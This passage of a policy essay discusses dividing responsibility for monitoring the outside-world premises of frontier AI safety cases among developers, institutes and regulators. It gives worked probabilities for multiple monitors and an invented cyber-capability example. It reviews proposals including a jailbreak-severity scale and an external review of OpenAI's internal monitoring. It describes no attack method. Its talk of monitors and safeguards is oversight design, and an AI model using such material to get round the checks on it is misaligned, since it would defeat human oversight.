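The government therefore had enough authority to restrict both models, but companies had no published criteria for which findings would lead to a restriction or what would end it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, objected to "ad hoc opaque politicized decisions" about access. By early July the White House was working on a more systematic process, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. But President Trump later praised self-policing,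 so a safety case can hardly rely on another such intervention. The European Commission at least has a written procedure for restricting a model, although it has not yet used that power.

### One accountable party or several monitors

These events support making one party accountable for the response. In each case, somebody could stop the system without waiting for others to agree, and everyone knew who had made the decision. But a single party may never learn that it needs to act, which is the argument for having several monitors.

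Suppose three monitors have chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 of noticing a particular change within a month. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the chance that at least one notices is 0.88. If the first two instead rely on the third monitor's report, they notice the change only when the third does, so the overall chance is 0.4. This is lower than the first monitor's 0.6 chance when it does its own work.

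Adding organisations therefore helps only if they bring separate evidence. A developer's logs, an institute's model tests and police records could reveal a change in three different ways. Three organisations that quote the same expert survey will all be wrong if the survey is wrong.

Someone who favours a single party can reply that monitors may not report everything they notice. Suppose each of the three independent monitors reports only half of what it notices, because it assumes that another will report the rest. Their chances of reporting the change fall to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, and the chance that at least one reports it is 0.58. The first monitor alone would do slightly better, at 0.6, if it always reported what it noticed.

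Several monitors also produce more false alarms than one. If each of three monitors raises a false alarm in 10% of months, at least one will do so in about 27% of months. A developer that had to reassess its case every time might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The two arguments are compatible because they mostly concern different tasks. Several parties can monitor the same premise, provided that each must report what it finds regardless of what the others do. One party can then be responsible for responding.

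### Dividing the five tasks

In an invented example, a developer releases a model on 1 January and offers its strongest cyber features only to hospitals, power companies and other defenders. The safety case assumes that nobody will be able to download a comparable open-weight model for four months, which gives the defenders time to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Four months is the low end of AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities, so the premise is plausible but could easily fail.

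| Task | Who does it | What happens in the example | How the handover can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the premises | Developer | Defines "comparable" as solving 40 of the 50 tasks in a named test and sets a review date | The definition is vague, or the institute cannot run the test |
| Observe the world | Institute | Tests each major new open-weight model | The result comes too late or uses a different test |
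| Judge whether a change matters | Developer, using a trigger that the regulator has fixed | Compares the result with a trigger of 30 tasks | The developer disputes the test only after seeing the result |
| Order a reassessment | Regulator | Gives the developer 20 days | The regulator does not know which safety cases depend on the premise |
| Revise the case and answer for it | Developer | Opens the cyber features to more defenders sooner | The developer looks only at its own marginal risk |

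The institute should measure premises that many safety cases share. The developer has to monitor those specific to its own product, since nobody else has much reason to. The regulator sets the figure that triggers action, but the developer should propose it, because the developer knows when its argument fails. If both agree on the figure before release, the developer cannot quietly raise it after an unwelcome result.

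Suppose an open-weight model that solves 32 tasks appears on 1 February. The institute takes two weeks to test it, and the regulator orders a reassessment on 17 February. The developer finishes the reassessment by 9 March. On 1 April another open-weight model solves 41 tasks, so the premise fails a month early. By then the developer has had more than three weeks to help additional defenders.

If the institute had taken three months to publish it, the February result would have come out on 1 May, a month after the premise failed. AISI took about that long to publish its 4.7-month doubling time. A trigger of 40 tasks would also have gone off too late, in April, when anyone could already download the model.

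An institute may also be unable to publish its results. The Center for AI Safety reports that in June, administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, to stop publishing its model evaluations. The restriction was not complete, since the results of CAISI's later joint test of Kimi K3 became public. A regulator could still receive an unpublished result, but a small developer that relied on published figures would not learn of it unless the regulator passed on the warning.

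The last handover can fail because a comparable open-weight model reduces the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the developer's own model adds, while increasing the total risk. The regulator should therefore require both figures in its order, so that the developer does not relax its safeguards in the month when defenders most need help.

### What published proposals assign

Recent proposals cover parts of this division, but none assigns all five tasks for external premises.

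Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose five areas of joint work: safety evaluations, verification of companies' commitments, incident reporting and response, governance of agents and open models, and help for countries with less expertise. They would divide responsibility according to each party's control over a system, access to information and ability to respond. These sensible criteria support giving observation and revision to different parties. In their executive summary, they also call for capability thresholds set in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, but they do not name a body there that could order a developer to reopen a safety case.

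*CENTRY* would automate much of the monitoring. Its software predicts how an AI system will interact with its environment, compares the prediction with what happens, infers the likely cause of any difference, and changes the way the system uses its data, hardware or models. So it observes, judges and responds in one continuous cycle. The paper divides the total risk R as follows:

R ≈ R⁽ᴰ⁾ + R⁽ᴴ⁾ + R⁽ᴹ⁾

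The three terms are the risks the method assigns to datasets, hardware and models. The basic version has no term for the outside world, although users can add one for the context of deployment. If twice as many attackers began using the system, the software might detect unusual interactions but count them as a risk from the model. Reducing the use of the model could still be a reasonable response, but the developer would not learn that attempts had doubled. If the new attackers used a rival's product, the software would probably detect nothing.

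*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private certifiers do much of the checking. The government would authorise and oversee several competing certifiers, and developers could choose whether to join. A developer that met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball argues that traditional regulators are unlikely to adapt quickly enough, which is a fair concern when a premise can fail in months. His list of possible safeguards, which he does not claim is complete, includes watching for illicit requests and giving models to the government for testing. It does not include measuring the state of defences or attackers who use other products, so someone else would have to supply those figures.

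A proposal from Anthropic deals mainly with how to judge the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. After the Fable 5 order, the company began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score them. A score would reflect how far the jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class.

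A shared score could give governments the trigger they lacked in June. However, the score depends on a comparison with existing tools, which is itself an external premise. The same jailbreak would score lower after a rival released a stronger model, so somebody would have to keep the comparison current. The companies are also writing the scale that could determine when a government restricts their products, so a regulator should review it before relying on it.

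Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions, but they sort unsolved problems into three types that suggest how to proceed: a lack of scientific agreement, a conflict with established risk management, and a failure to apply accepted methods. Counting attackers who use open-weight models belongs mainly to the first type and needs research. Keeping a register with an owner and a review date for each premise belongs to the third, because other industries already do this. Developers could start the register now, without waiting for a solution to the counting problem.

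### Confidentiality, cost and blame

The parties need not share everything. This matters because a developer may object that attackers could use its list of premises to find weaknesses in the safety case, and that rivals could use it to learn about the developer's plans. The institute needs to know which quantity to measure and which test to use, and the regulator needs to know the threshold. For example, the institute could publish that an open-weight model solved 32 tasks without knowing which companies had set their threshold at 30.

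Companies also worry about sharing safety information with one another, and Ball warns that doing so could break antitrust law. He suggests that a government or private body act as an intermediary, which is another reason to have a public body combine the companies' forecasts.

Strict confidentiality would still weaken the arrangement. After METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring last summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Such terms may suit a review of one company's security flaws, but if an institute accepted them for a figure that several safety cases rely on, other developers might never learn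 that their premise had failed.

The objection about cost has some force. In the detection example, one monitor gives a 0.6 chance of detection, a second raises it to 0.8, and a third raises it to 0.88. If each costs €200,000 a year, the third adds 8 percentage points for the same price as the first, which added 60. A third monitor may be worth paying for when failure would be permanent, as with the release of a dangerous model's weights, but one is probably enough for a premise that changes slowly.

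Developers already spend a good deal on monitoring their own systems. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A quarterly check of a few outside figures should cost much less.

Finally, dividing the work makes it easier for each party to blame the others, which was one reason for giving it all to the developer. Giving each task a named owner and a deadline would let an investigator see who failed to do what. The developer should still be responsible for deciding to rely on someone else's figure, especially if the figure was a year old or came from an unsuitable test. If a recent and suitable figure turned out to be wrong, it would be unfair to blame the developer for the mistake, but the developer would still have to act as soon as it learned of it.

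This reply works only while the developer can change the system. If the developer has published the model's weights, a regulator could still require it to reconsider its next release, but whoever can protect the likely targets, such as a national cyber agency, would have to respond urgently to the failed premise. The developer should therefore name that agency in its register before release and confirm that it has agreed to receive the warning.
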